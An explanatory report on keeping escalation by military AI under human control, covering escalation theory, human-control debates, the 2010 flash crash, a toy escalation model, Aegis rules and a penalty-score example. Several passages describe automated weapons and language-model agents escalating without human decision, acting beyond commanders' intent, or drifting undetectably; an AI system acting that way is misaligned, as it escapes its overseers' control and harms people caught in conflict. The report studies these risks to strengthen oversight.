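# Specifying goals for military AI so that escalation stays under meaningful human control

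## What do escalation and human control mean when a machine takes part in military decisions?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, steer and fire weapons, assess crises and draft plans. People give each system an objective and constraints, which are limits it may not cross even when crossing them would serve the objective. They also decide when the system must wait for a human decision. Most public argument about these systems concerns whom they might wrongly kill. A separate worry is that machines following their instructions might escalate a conflict, meaning widen or intensify it, when no responsible person chose to do so.

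### How conflicts escalate

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force by the American policy institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A threshold is a line that, when crossed, changes how the other side responds, such as a border or the first use of a particular weapon. Thresholds exist in people's minds and correspond poorly to physical damage. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and destruction than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. Violence can also increase without escalation. American submarines went from sinking very little Japanese shipping to destroying Japan's economy, and no single attack along the way changed the terms of the conflict.

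Thresholds are subjective, so one side can cross the other's without noticing. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. Nobody had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

The RAND researchers distinguish three mechanisms of escalation. In deliberate escalation, one side knowingly crosses a threshold because it hopes to gain, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British economy. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China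 would intervene, and China sent in its army. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

These kinds of escalation also call for different remedies. Threats may deter a government that is weighing whether to escalate, but not one that doesn't realize it has that choice. The RAND researchers recommend addressing the second case by finding out where the enemy's thresholds lie and stating one's own. They recommend guarding against accidents with training, reliable equipment and suitable rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use violence.

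Machines make it harder to sort escalation into types. Suppose a defence system follows its settings exactly and fires at an aircraft its commander would have spared. The escalation is accidental even though nothing malfunctioned, because no one in authority intended that shot. If the commander did want the aircraft shot down but misjudged how the enemy would react, the escalation is inadvertent, whether a person or a program fired the missile.

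The best-known image of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, built his 1965 book *On Escalation* around one with 44 rungs. It starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends at "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect magazine, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung fifteen. Kahn wanted to show that even a nuclear war might proceed in steps, with choices at each one. He offered the ladder as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022). In *On Escalation*, he thought annihilation unlikely to come through accident and feared instead that nations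 might choose to escalate.

The RAND researchers object that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes deliberate effort, whereas escalation can be unintentional and is usually easier than de-escalation. They prefer to compare escalation to people crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. They also doubt that the rungs have a fixed order, since it is unclear whether the first bombing of a city ranks above the first gas attack on soldiers. The mountainside seems the better comparison for automated systems, because the fear is of escalation that nobody chose.

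That fear can be overdone. A commentary from the MIT Center for International Studies points out that truly inadvertent wars, those that break out without policymakers' authorisation, have been rare. But this evidence concerns how wars begin more than how they escalate, and it comes from a history in which people took nearly every step and could hesitate before the next.

### Where AI enters

AI has been in weapons longer than in any other part of military decision-making. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition given in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Navies have had weapons close to this for decades. The American Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in the late 1970s. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications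 of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes its tracking and targeting as fully automatic. A newer type, the loitering munition, is an expendable drone that hovers over an area until it finds something to hit. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Their precise target is unclear at launch.

A weapon of this kind can escalate a conflict by misreading an ambiguous act. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Soldiers make that mistake too, but copies of one program may all make it at the same time if they face the same ambiguous signal.

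Decision-support systems work earlier in the process. They assess a situation or propose actions, and a person formally decides. Examples include the American Project Maven and Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza from October 2023. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets and that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. Bode identifies two biases that weaken such approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and action bias is a preference for doing something over doing nothing.

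Here escalation could come through the number of targets. An officer approves each one, but perhaps nobody decides how large the campaign should become. Escalation could also come through the ranking of options. Software that scored weapons by their fitness for the task would have recommended the Tomahawks in Bosnia for the same reason the human planners did, and would have left out the same consideration.

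Language models, AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions, are the newest type of military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built for command, targeting and report-writing, and ChatBIT, from the Chinese military. According to public records up to 2024, both had been demonstrated but not deployed. A language model that acts as an agent can draft a series of moves and revise it as reports arrive. Each move may look like a reasonable response to the last one even as the series as a whole escalates, a tendency that researchers look for in simulated crises. A model can also do harm when it only gives advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that commanders may defer to faulty planning advice, and that the behaviour of advisory models may drift over time in ways their operators cannot detect.

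### From a political aim to a machine setting

The instructions for any military system start as someone's political aim. For example, a government might send a warship into contested waters and want to defend it without starting a war. Defending the ship can conflict with avoiding war, and ministers may prefer not to say which takes priority.

The commander turns the aim into a mission to hold a position, protect the ship and avoid provocation. The commander has to guess what the other side would find provoking. Rules of engagement then turn the mission into conditions. They might let the crew fire on an aircraft that attacks or shows a clear intention to attack, and forbid pursuit beyond a certain line. Finally, an officer configures the ship's defence system. The officer might set it to engage any object within ten kilometres that approaches above a certain speed and sends no friendly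 signal.

By this point "hostile intention" has become a speed and a distance. No sensor measures whether a war is about to start, so "without starting a war" has disappeared unless someone further up the chain turned it into a sector where the system may not fire or a mode in which it waits for a person. Half of the government's aim can therefore be missing from the machine's settings even if everyone in the chain did competent work and the machine performs exactly as its makers promised.

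The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes settings that a force can use to limit a system. It can confine the system to a geographic area or have it look for "signatures" such as the radio frequencies of enemy radar. These limits specify places and objects, but not consequences. The paper treats the main task as making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That is not enough to control escalation, because the commander's order may already have lost part of what the government wanted.

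Aims also change after someone has fixed the settings. The same paper describes an attack on an authorised target that becomes "unintended" because the two sides negotiate a cease-fire before the strike. Pentagon policy addresses this by requiring systems to finish within the period their commanders intended, or else to stop or ask for further human input. This helps with a cease-fire if the period is short, but it helps less when the political situation changes within minutes.

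Crews without AI have lost the political aim in much the same way. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the destroyer USS *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin, *Maddox* and a second destroyer defended themselves for hours against further attacks that historians now recognise never happened. The crews acted properly in defending their ships. The false alarm was an accident, but Washington escalated deliberately on the basis of the crews' mistaken report. It launched air strikes on North Vietnam, and three days after the false alarm Congress authorised the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

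### Control, judgment and the loop

Writers usually describe people's place in such a chain in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can veto actions already under way, and a person out of the loop does neither. A remotely piloted drone that fires only on its crew's command keeps people in the loop. The French Crotale air-defence system detects and tracks targets automatically and puts its operator on the loop, with limited time to override the software's choice of sensor. Israel's Harpy NG leaves people out of the loop. It can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, search for enemy radars and attack them with no further human involvement, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021).

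Outsiders often cannot tell which position applies. In 2021 a UN panel of experts concluded that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used a Turkish loitering munition, the Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. Bode recounts that STM had earlier advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Even a person in the loop may have little control. Bode finds that in air defence the person often has only a couple of seconds to decide.

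"Meaningful human control" was meant to set a higher standard, requiring that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system to decide on its use of force and to answer for it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the British campaign group Article 36 with coining the phrase. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the promise meant little as it stood. Someone sets some parameters before a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 considered that insufficient. It wanted every individual attack to meet three conditions. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for choosing the target, the mission's objectives and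 the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase spread quickly through the talks that states hold under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, partly because its vagueness appealed to many governments. Some speakers dropped the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR soon asked whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. By 2018, according to Human Rights Watch (2018), virtually all states at the talks accepted that humans must keep control over the use of force, and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control should not be illusory.

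The United States prefers another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. American officials explained in their 2018 paper why they distinguish judgment from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment if he just presses a button by reflex to approve what the machine recommends. Automation can also serve people's intentions better by taking control away from them. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so that a gun defending a ship against missiles may need less human involvement than other weapons.

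The button example is good, but it hardly refutes Article 36, whose demand for information already rules out blind approval. The real difference between the two phrases is that Article 36 wants a minimum that every attack must meet, while the United States lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation, and openly permits weapons that make targeting "decisions". A standard that varies so widely gives outsiders little to check. Mako and Al-Thani grant that the American approach has practical advantages, but think it risks becoming "more formal than substantive" without stronger safeguards.

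States still disagreed at the March 2026 session. More than 70 supported a binding standard of human control, while the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Jurist reports that in November the convention's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and will decide its legal force later.

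Both camps argue mostly in terms of humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. Amoroso and Tamburrini base their case for human control on the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion and take precautions, as well as on concerns about responsibility and human dignity. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". These concerns are serious, but a strike can satisfy all of them and still escalate a war. The Tomahawks in Bosnia, for example, hit an air-defence site, and the planners who ordered the strike knew what weapon they were using and what they were aiming at.

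The political scientist Barry Posen described a graver case in the 1980s. He predicted that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would routinely attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines. Soviet leaders might then fear losing their early warning and their ability to retaliate, and might use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. An officer could lawfully approve every one of these strikes, because radars and submarines are military targets. A weapon that homes in on radar signals would easily pass the test of distinction, because civilian objects seldom emit them. But the signal alone may not show whether the radar is also part of a nuclear power's early-warning system.

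## How can automated systems escalate a conflict that nobody decided to escalate?

The NATO officers Posen describes would have chosen each of their strikes, but automated forces could respond to one another many times before anyone on either side made a decision. The exchange could grow without any machine malfunctioning.

Two states might patrol a disputed strait with unmanned boats. The first state's boats switch on their targeting radar whenever a foreign vessel comes within two kilometres. The second state's designers regard this as preparation for an attack, so their boats jam the radar and call in the three nearest boats. The first state's designers expect an enemy to jam before it shoots, so their boats fire warning shots when a larger force jams them. The second state's boats return fire at anything that shoots. A careful officer could approve any one of these rules, but together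 they cause a firefight that neither state intended, even though every boat works as designed. Nobody reviewed the combination because each state keeps its own rules secret.

The American digital-rights group EFF considers interactions like these the greatest risk of military AI, especially between the systems of opposing nations, and expects them to be impossible to model. Until its boats encounter the enemy's in the strait, a state can test them only against a guess at the enemy's software.

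People watching the exchange may not be able to stop it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explains why in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016). He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which trouble in one part of a system reaches the next so quickly that people have no time to absorb it. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Within 13 seconds of the first fault, several automatic safety devices and the operators had all acted, but none of them had dealt with the cause. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Officers watching the strait would face a similar puzzle as they saw radar, jamming and gunfire in quick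 succession, and the enemy would not explain its own actions.

### A minimal model

If the first act in such an exchange has an intensity of 1, and each reply is *k* times as strong as the act it answers, the intensity after *n* replies is *k*ⁿ. The exchange grows exponentially if *k* is above 1, dies away if *k* is below 1, and stays level if *k* is exactly 1.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the systems reply every 10 seconds and a person reviews the situation every five minutes. Thirty replies then occur between reviews. If each reply multiplies the intensity by 1.2 (*k* = 1.2), it grows to about 237 times its starting level by the next review. If *k* is 0.9, it falls to about 4 percent of that level, and the reviewer may find nothing worth reporting.

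| Strength of each reply (*k*) | Intensity after 1 minute (6 replies) | Intensity after 5 minutes (30 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 237 |

*k* can reach 1.2 without anyone ordering it. Both sides might tell their systems to reply exactly in kind, but if their sensors overestimate each incoming act by a fifth, each reply will be a fifth larger than the act it answers. A designer might also add a small margin so that a reply doesn't look weak. After one minute the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 still looks modest, and a short test could easily miss it.

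A ceiling on intensity helps, as long as it works without waiting for the reviewer. Suppose neither system may go beyond three times the starting level. Six replies bring the intensity to 2.99 times that level, so the seventh reaches the ceiling after 70 seconds, almost four minutes before the next scheduled review.

The exchange can escalate even if one side replies with less force than it receives. If one side replies at 1.2 times and the other at 0.9, each pair of replies multiplies the intensity by 1.08, and it still roughly triples in five minutes. The exchange shrinks only if the milder side answers with less than about 83 percent of what it receives. A ceiling on one side alone stops the growth. If only the first side stops at 3, the second, replying at 1.2 times, keeps answering with 3.6, and the exchange levels off there. But the side with the ceiling then receives stronger attacks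 than it launches, and its government may soon want to lift the limit.

The model leaves out most of what makes a conflict political. It measures intensity on one scale with no thresholds, although a single shot across a border may matter more than a hundredfold increase in jamming. It keeps *k* constant, but real forces run short of ammunition and real governments become frightened or look for a way out. It includes no third parties or messages, and it assumes that every act gets a response. The model is useful for showing how much escalation depends on the number of replies that fit between two human decisions, but these omissions mean that the 237 is not a forecast.

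### The flash crash

The best-documented case of automated programs driving one another to an outcome nobody wanted comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. Staff from two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the staff's account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

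At 2:32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program whose objective was to match 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". In this report's terms, the program had an objective but lacked a needed constraint on price or time. The rule also created a loop, because any rise in trading, including trading by other programs, made this one sell faster. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day.

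At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, though traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and the E-mini soon began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

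The fastest trading programs carried on that day as they did on ordinary days, much like the boats in the strait. Kirilenko and colleagues examined trading records for the E-mini from that day and the three days before it, and found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, although the slower market makers did. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts at once, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

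The big seller's share of the blame is less clear. CME Group, which owns the exchange, replied in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) that the sale was a genuine hedge and made up less than 9 percent of the volume while it lasted. That is a fair point about size, but it doesn't show that the sale was harmless when buyers were disappearing.

### From flash crash to flash war

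Scharre drew the military parallel in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Armies want autonomous weapons because fast reactions win fights, but the same speed could let an accident spiral into a "flash war" before people regained control. He expects competition to push even reluctant armies to build them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group, he recalled that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, had asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines make bad decisions but make them faster.

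The main weakness in the comparison, as Scharre points out, makes the military case look worse, because no one can halt two hostile navies the way an exchange can halt trading. The Chicago exchange could stop every E-mini trader at the same instant, so nobody lost by stopping. A navy that ceases fire alone has to trust that the other will do the same. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urges military leaders to learn from the financial regulators' response. Military leaders can copy the automatic halt, but each side can impose it only on itself.

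The halt could stop trading in the E-mini because it traded on a single exchange. Shares traded in many places, and their prices kept falling. In the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), a panel of economists, former regulators and finance executives praised the five-second halt but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real bad news were driving the fall. They feared a series of halts in which only algorithms had time to respond. By then, regulators and exchanges had introduced a rule that stopped trading in a share on all markets for at least five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. That gave people some time to think, while the five-second halt gave them almost none. The shorter halt worked because other programs placed orders during it, so it is more an example of a good constraint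 than of human control.

Markets and wars differ in two further ways, one that makes escalation harder to stop in war and one that makes it easier. Low prices attract buyers, which slows a crash, and exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. Damage in war more often provokes revenge, and it can't be undone. However, automated systems that stop acting can make a crash worse. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee described how some trading programs withdraw when conditions are uncertain, and prices fall further when there are no buyers. In war, holding fire usually calms an exchange of fire, so designers can make a weapon stop firing when its readings make no sense, although this may leave its own ship exposed.

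### A wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame that explored how autonomous systems might affect a crisis between conventionally armed forces. Human players commanded the forces and could set their systems to different levels of autonomy. Deterrence had until then meant people trying to dissuade other people, and the researchers wanted to see what happened to it when machines made some of the decisions.

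The players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how far their systems could act alone. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not sought. RAND calls this escalation inadvertent, which fits if the act in question is a player's deliberate choice of setting. However, commanders may not have intended the individual shots that follow from that choice.

Deliberately handing control to machines to show resolve is a more believable route to disaster than generals forgetting to supervise them. Handing over control shows resolve because it makes holding back harder, but the other side might not notice. An enemy can see a warship leave port, while a software setting is close to invisible. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries would struggle to verify one another's promises about human control for much the same reason. A commander could therefore take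 on the full risk of a more autonomous setting and get little of the deterrence.

RAND's researchers also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In the minimal model, an exchange ends as soon as one side stays silent, because there is nothing left to multiply, but a real system might interpret the silence as a pause to reload. The researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. Their study was exploratory, and they asked for games with more scenarios, so it can illustrate how escalation can happen when people play with such forces but cannot show how often it would happen.

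Chinese military academics speculate about a similar loss of control, a "battlefield singularity" at which combat outpaces human decision-making, according to Foreign Policy. An article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a Chinese theory of victory that depends on controlling escalation so that events stay predictable and Beijing sets their course. Chinese military writers hope that AI will give them more of this control, but their commanders would lose it if the singularity arrived.

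The American article finds a gap in the Chinese writing that would matter even if events moved at human speed. The Chinese writers want to deter an enemy from escalating while they prepare the battlefield, but they lack assessments of which of their own deterrent moves the enemy might see as escalatory. Engineers cannot program a system to respect a threshold that their own strategists have not tried to identify. The Chinese writers have also published little on how the United States would interpret China's introduction of military AI.

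### What slows a real conflict

No war on record began because automated systems reacted to one another. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a body of research predicting that AI will bring flash wars. That prediction is based on reasoning, a comparison with markets, and a few games.

In the closest military accidents, one side's machine made an error that did not set off a chain of replies. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing the crew. CNAS recounts that the system for recognising friendly aircraft performed badly and the human operator accepted the computer's identification. The absence of flash wars so far is weak evidence that they are unlikely, because hostile automated forces have had few chances to provoke each other. Scharre notes that navies have seldom used their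 ships' automatic defensive modes in combat.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, argues that many common fears about military AI ignore the larger process in which a force uses a weapon. Planners, commanders and lawyers make decisions long before a missile's software does. The study judged the risk from these concerns to be low, but it measured risk in civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. A process that is good at preventing those may have no step at which anyone considers how the enemy will respond.

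Distance is a stronger reason for doubt. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI will not eliminate the time missiles and aircraft need to reach their targets. He imagined an exchange that might be over within ten hours, with missiles taking perhaps 20 minutes to arrive. He thought even a lightning ground invasion would need days. With his figures, the model produces thirty replies in ten hours, and with *k* at 1.2 they still multiply the intensity by 237, if the combatants have that many missiles. But a person who reviews events every five minutes gets four chances to intervene before each reply, instead of one chance every thirty replies.

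This protection is weakest where forces are already close together. Rival ships and aircraft often operate within easy range of each other in peacetime, and the boats in the strait need almost no travel time. Scharre makes an explicit exception for cyberspace, where he says Russian attacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. He expects attackers and defenders there to hand control to machines much sooner than armies do. He thinks fighting too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away on land, at sea and in the air, mainly because armed forces are slow to buy new technology and slower to reorganise around it. Better AI alone would not remove that obstacle, though a war might.

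The last check on escalation is political choice. A government that learns of a firefight between unmanned boats can apologise, offer compensation or decline to treat the loss as a cause for war, which should be easier when no sailors have died. But it first has to work out what happened. Scharre worries that when a machine does something surprising, the other side won't know whether the government that deployed it intended the action. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, warns that relying too heavily on AI could cause unintended engagements and leave less room for timely diplomacy.

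A flash incident followed by a human decision therefore seems more likely than a war fought entirely by machines. A mistaken report of an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin was enough for the US government to choose air strikes. If automated boats clashed, the report of an attack would be true, and ministers might have to respond before they could find out that neither government had ordered the attack.

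## How is a goal written into a military AI system?

The unmanned boats in the strait fired on one another because designers on each side had decided beforehand how their boats should behave. People can write such decisions into a system as rules that link conditions to actions, as limits on a mission, as a numerical score, or as plain-language instructions to a language model. Many systems combine these forms, each of which can express part of what a government wants in a crisis.

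### Engagement rules set in advance

Aegis, a combat system on American warships, defends a ship against aircraft, missiles, surface vessels and submarines. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, Aegis runs on simple if-then code, so people can in principle specify its behaviour completely.

The ship's own crew writes many of the conditions. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a study by a US Navy commander, describes the procedure. Before a deployment, the crew gathers the characteristics of likely threats in the region. Operators then enter "doctrine statements" at a console. A statement can refer to a contact's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. It can also refer to the contact's identity and its reply to the electronic signal the ship uses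 to identify friendly contacts. The crew should update the statements whenever the ship moves to another region.

Once the radar picks something up, Aegis classifies it by these characteristics. If the contact looks hostile, the system calculates how to hit it, selects a weapon and can launch without human help. The American naval command NAVSEA says the automation at the core of Aegis minimises dependence on operators. But Montgomery found that the Navy deliberately makes the system pause for a person before launch. The crew writes that pause into the doctrine statements, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers altogether.

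The operators Montgomery interviewed had little confidence in letting Aegis fire by itself, partly because its radar can show false contacts and miss real ones, and partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. For example, one statement might require the system to engage any fast, low contact that approaches without a friendly reply, while another might require it to hold fire in a sector that airliners use. Whether the system fires on such a contact in that sector depends on which statement takes priority. A crew with dozens of statements may not have checked every such pair, so even a completely specified system can surprise them.

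Rules like these can express a threshold if it is a line on a map or a speed, for example by forbidding any engagement beyond a border. But the conditions that Montgomery lists describe only the contact, so they cannot distinguish a week of negotiations from a week of threats. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, gives a scenario for a related ship-defence system in which the response depends on how an aircraft is labelled. As the label changes from unknown to hostile, the system alerts the officers, who first engage semi-automatically and then let it make the last kills automatically.

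Montgomery attributes the Navy's caution with Aegis partly to the geopolitical consequences of a misfire. China might take an accidental launch near one of the reefs it holds in the South China Sea as an attack on its sovereignty. So the Navy considers escalation, but it relies on the captain and the key to prevent it, because the doctrine statements can't express it. Montgomery thinks this safeguard is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster. She imagines a destroyer near such a reef, with Aegis set to ask permission, that is lost when the crew has less than five seconds to respond.

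The American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 had the opposite problem. The Army had trained their operators to trust the automatic mode, which would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days of the war, Montgomery reports, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries applied their if-then rules as written, but the rules and settings were meant for heavy missile attacks, not for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, including the shooting down of the British Tornado. In another, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. After a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, commanders told operators to stop using the fully automatic modes.

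### Limits on the mission

A commander can also let the weapon find its own targets but restrict its mission. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that an autonomous weapon strikes when its surroundings trigger it, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. They recommend limits on the type of target, the task, the area, the duration and the effects, along with a way to deactivate the weapon. These limits reduce the user's uncertainty but do not eliminate it.

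American weapons have long used such limits. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021) explains that designers store approved targets in a library, and a weapon that finds no match does not attack. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, sat on the deep ocean floor, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Work judges that the risk of hitting the wrong target was extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

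That is a strong case for the mine under humanitarian law but a weaker one on escalation. If CAPTOR's library of sounds included those of submarines carrying nuclear missiles, the mine could have destroyed part of the Soviet deterrent without breaking any of its limits. Posen feared the same result from lawful attacks by human crews.

Limits on area and duration affect each other. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large and may contain more vessels that are not the target.

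Similar concerns ended the American LOCAAS programme. This small loitering weapon, designed to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything in its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let a person check on the weapon, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

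The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires a weapon to stop or ask for input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. This rule is easier to apply to a missile that flies for minutes than to a vehicle that stays at sea for a long time. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project is working on the harder case for undersea vehicles, which must follow their commander's intent far from home and with little contact. The longer such a vehicle operates, the more likely it is that the commander's intent has changed.

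A limit on the number of engagements does the most to stop a runaway exchange. Hardware sometimes sets this limit. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which selects and attacks an armoured vehicle, so one bomb can make at most 40 attacks. For a gun or a fleet of drones, software can count shots and stop firing at a set number until a person allows more. Like the ceiling in the minimal model, the limit holds however the enemy behaves. But it counts all shots equally, even though one hit on an early-warning radar could matter more than 40 hits on trucks.

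### A score to maximise

Engagement rules and mission limits work best in situations that someone foresaw. A numerical score lets a system compare actions in situations the rules don't cover. Planning software can calculate the score of each available action and pick the highest. The score can also be used in training, where an algorithm adjusts a program over many simulated engagements towards behaviour that scores well. People can edit the formula in planning software the day before a mission, but a trained system may contain no such formula, so changing its priorities can mean training it again.

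A simple score that takes escalation into account is

**score = V − λE**

where V is the value of an action to the mission, E is its escalation cost, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight on that cost. The system chooses the action with the highest score. In an invented example, a ship guards a stretch of water as an unknown vessel approaches. It can hold its fire, warn the vessel or strike it.

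| Action | V | E | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 | V with a deadline | Score with a deadline, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Warn | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −6 | −8 |
| Strike | 10 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 10 | −2 |

When λ, the weight on escalation, is 1, the system strikes, because a strike scores 4 and a warning scores 3. When λ is 2, it warns. A strike is worth 6 more to the mission than a warning, but its escalation score is 5 higher, so the system strikes whenever λ is below 6/5, or 1.2. If λ is above 4, it neither strikes nor warns.

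Suppose the ship must now clear the water by a deadline, and missing it would seriously harm the mission. Holding is now worth −10 to the mission and warning −6, while a strike is still worth 10. Although λ is still 2 and the escalation costs are the same, the system strikes, because striking scores −2 overall, compared with −8 for warning and −10 for holding. The deadline has widened the gap in mission value between striking and warning from 6 to 16, and λ would now have to exceed 3.2 to prevent the strike. An officer who had tested the system without a deadline would have seen it warn and might have thought that setting λ to 2 left a comfortable margin. Researchers have looked for a similar effect of deadlines on language models in simulated crises.

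The λE term is a penalty on escalation, but a system will still escalate if the mission is valuable enough. A constraint removes an action before the system compares scores. If the ship may not strike without a person's approval, the system can only compare holding (−10) with warning (−8), so it warns, and it would still warn if a strike were worth a thousand.

The constraint blocks the strike and leaves the warning available. Raising λ cannot achieve the same result. With a λ of 3.5, the ship would issue a warning with or without this deadline, but a more urgent deadline would still lead it to strike. A λ above 4 would prevent a strike under greater time pressure, but the ship would then neither fire nor warn, even though a warning might have turned the vessel away.

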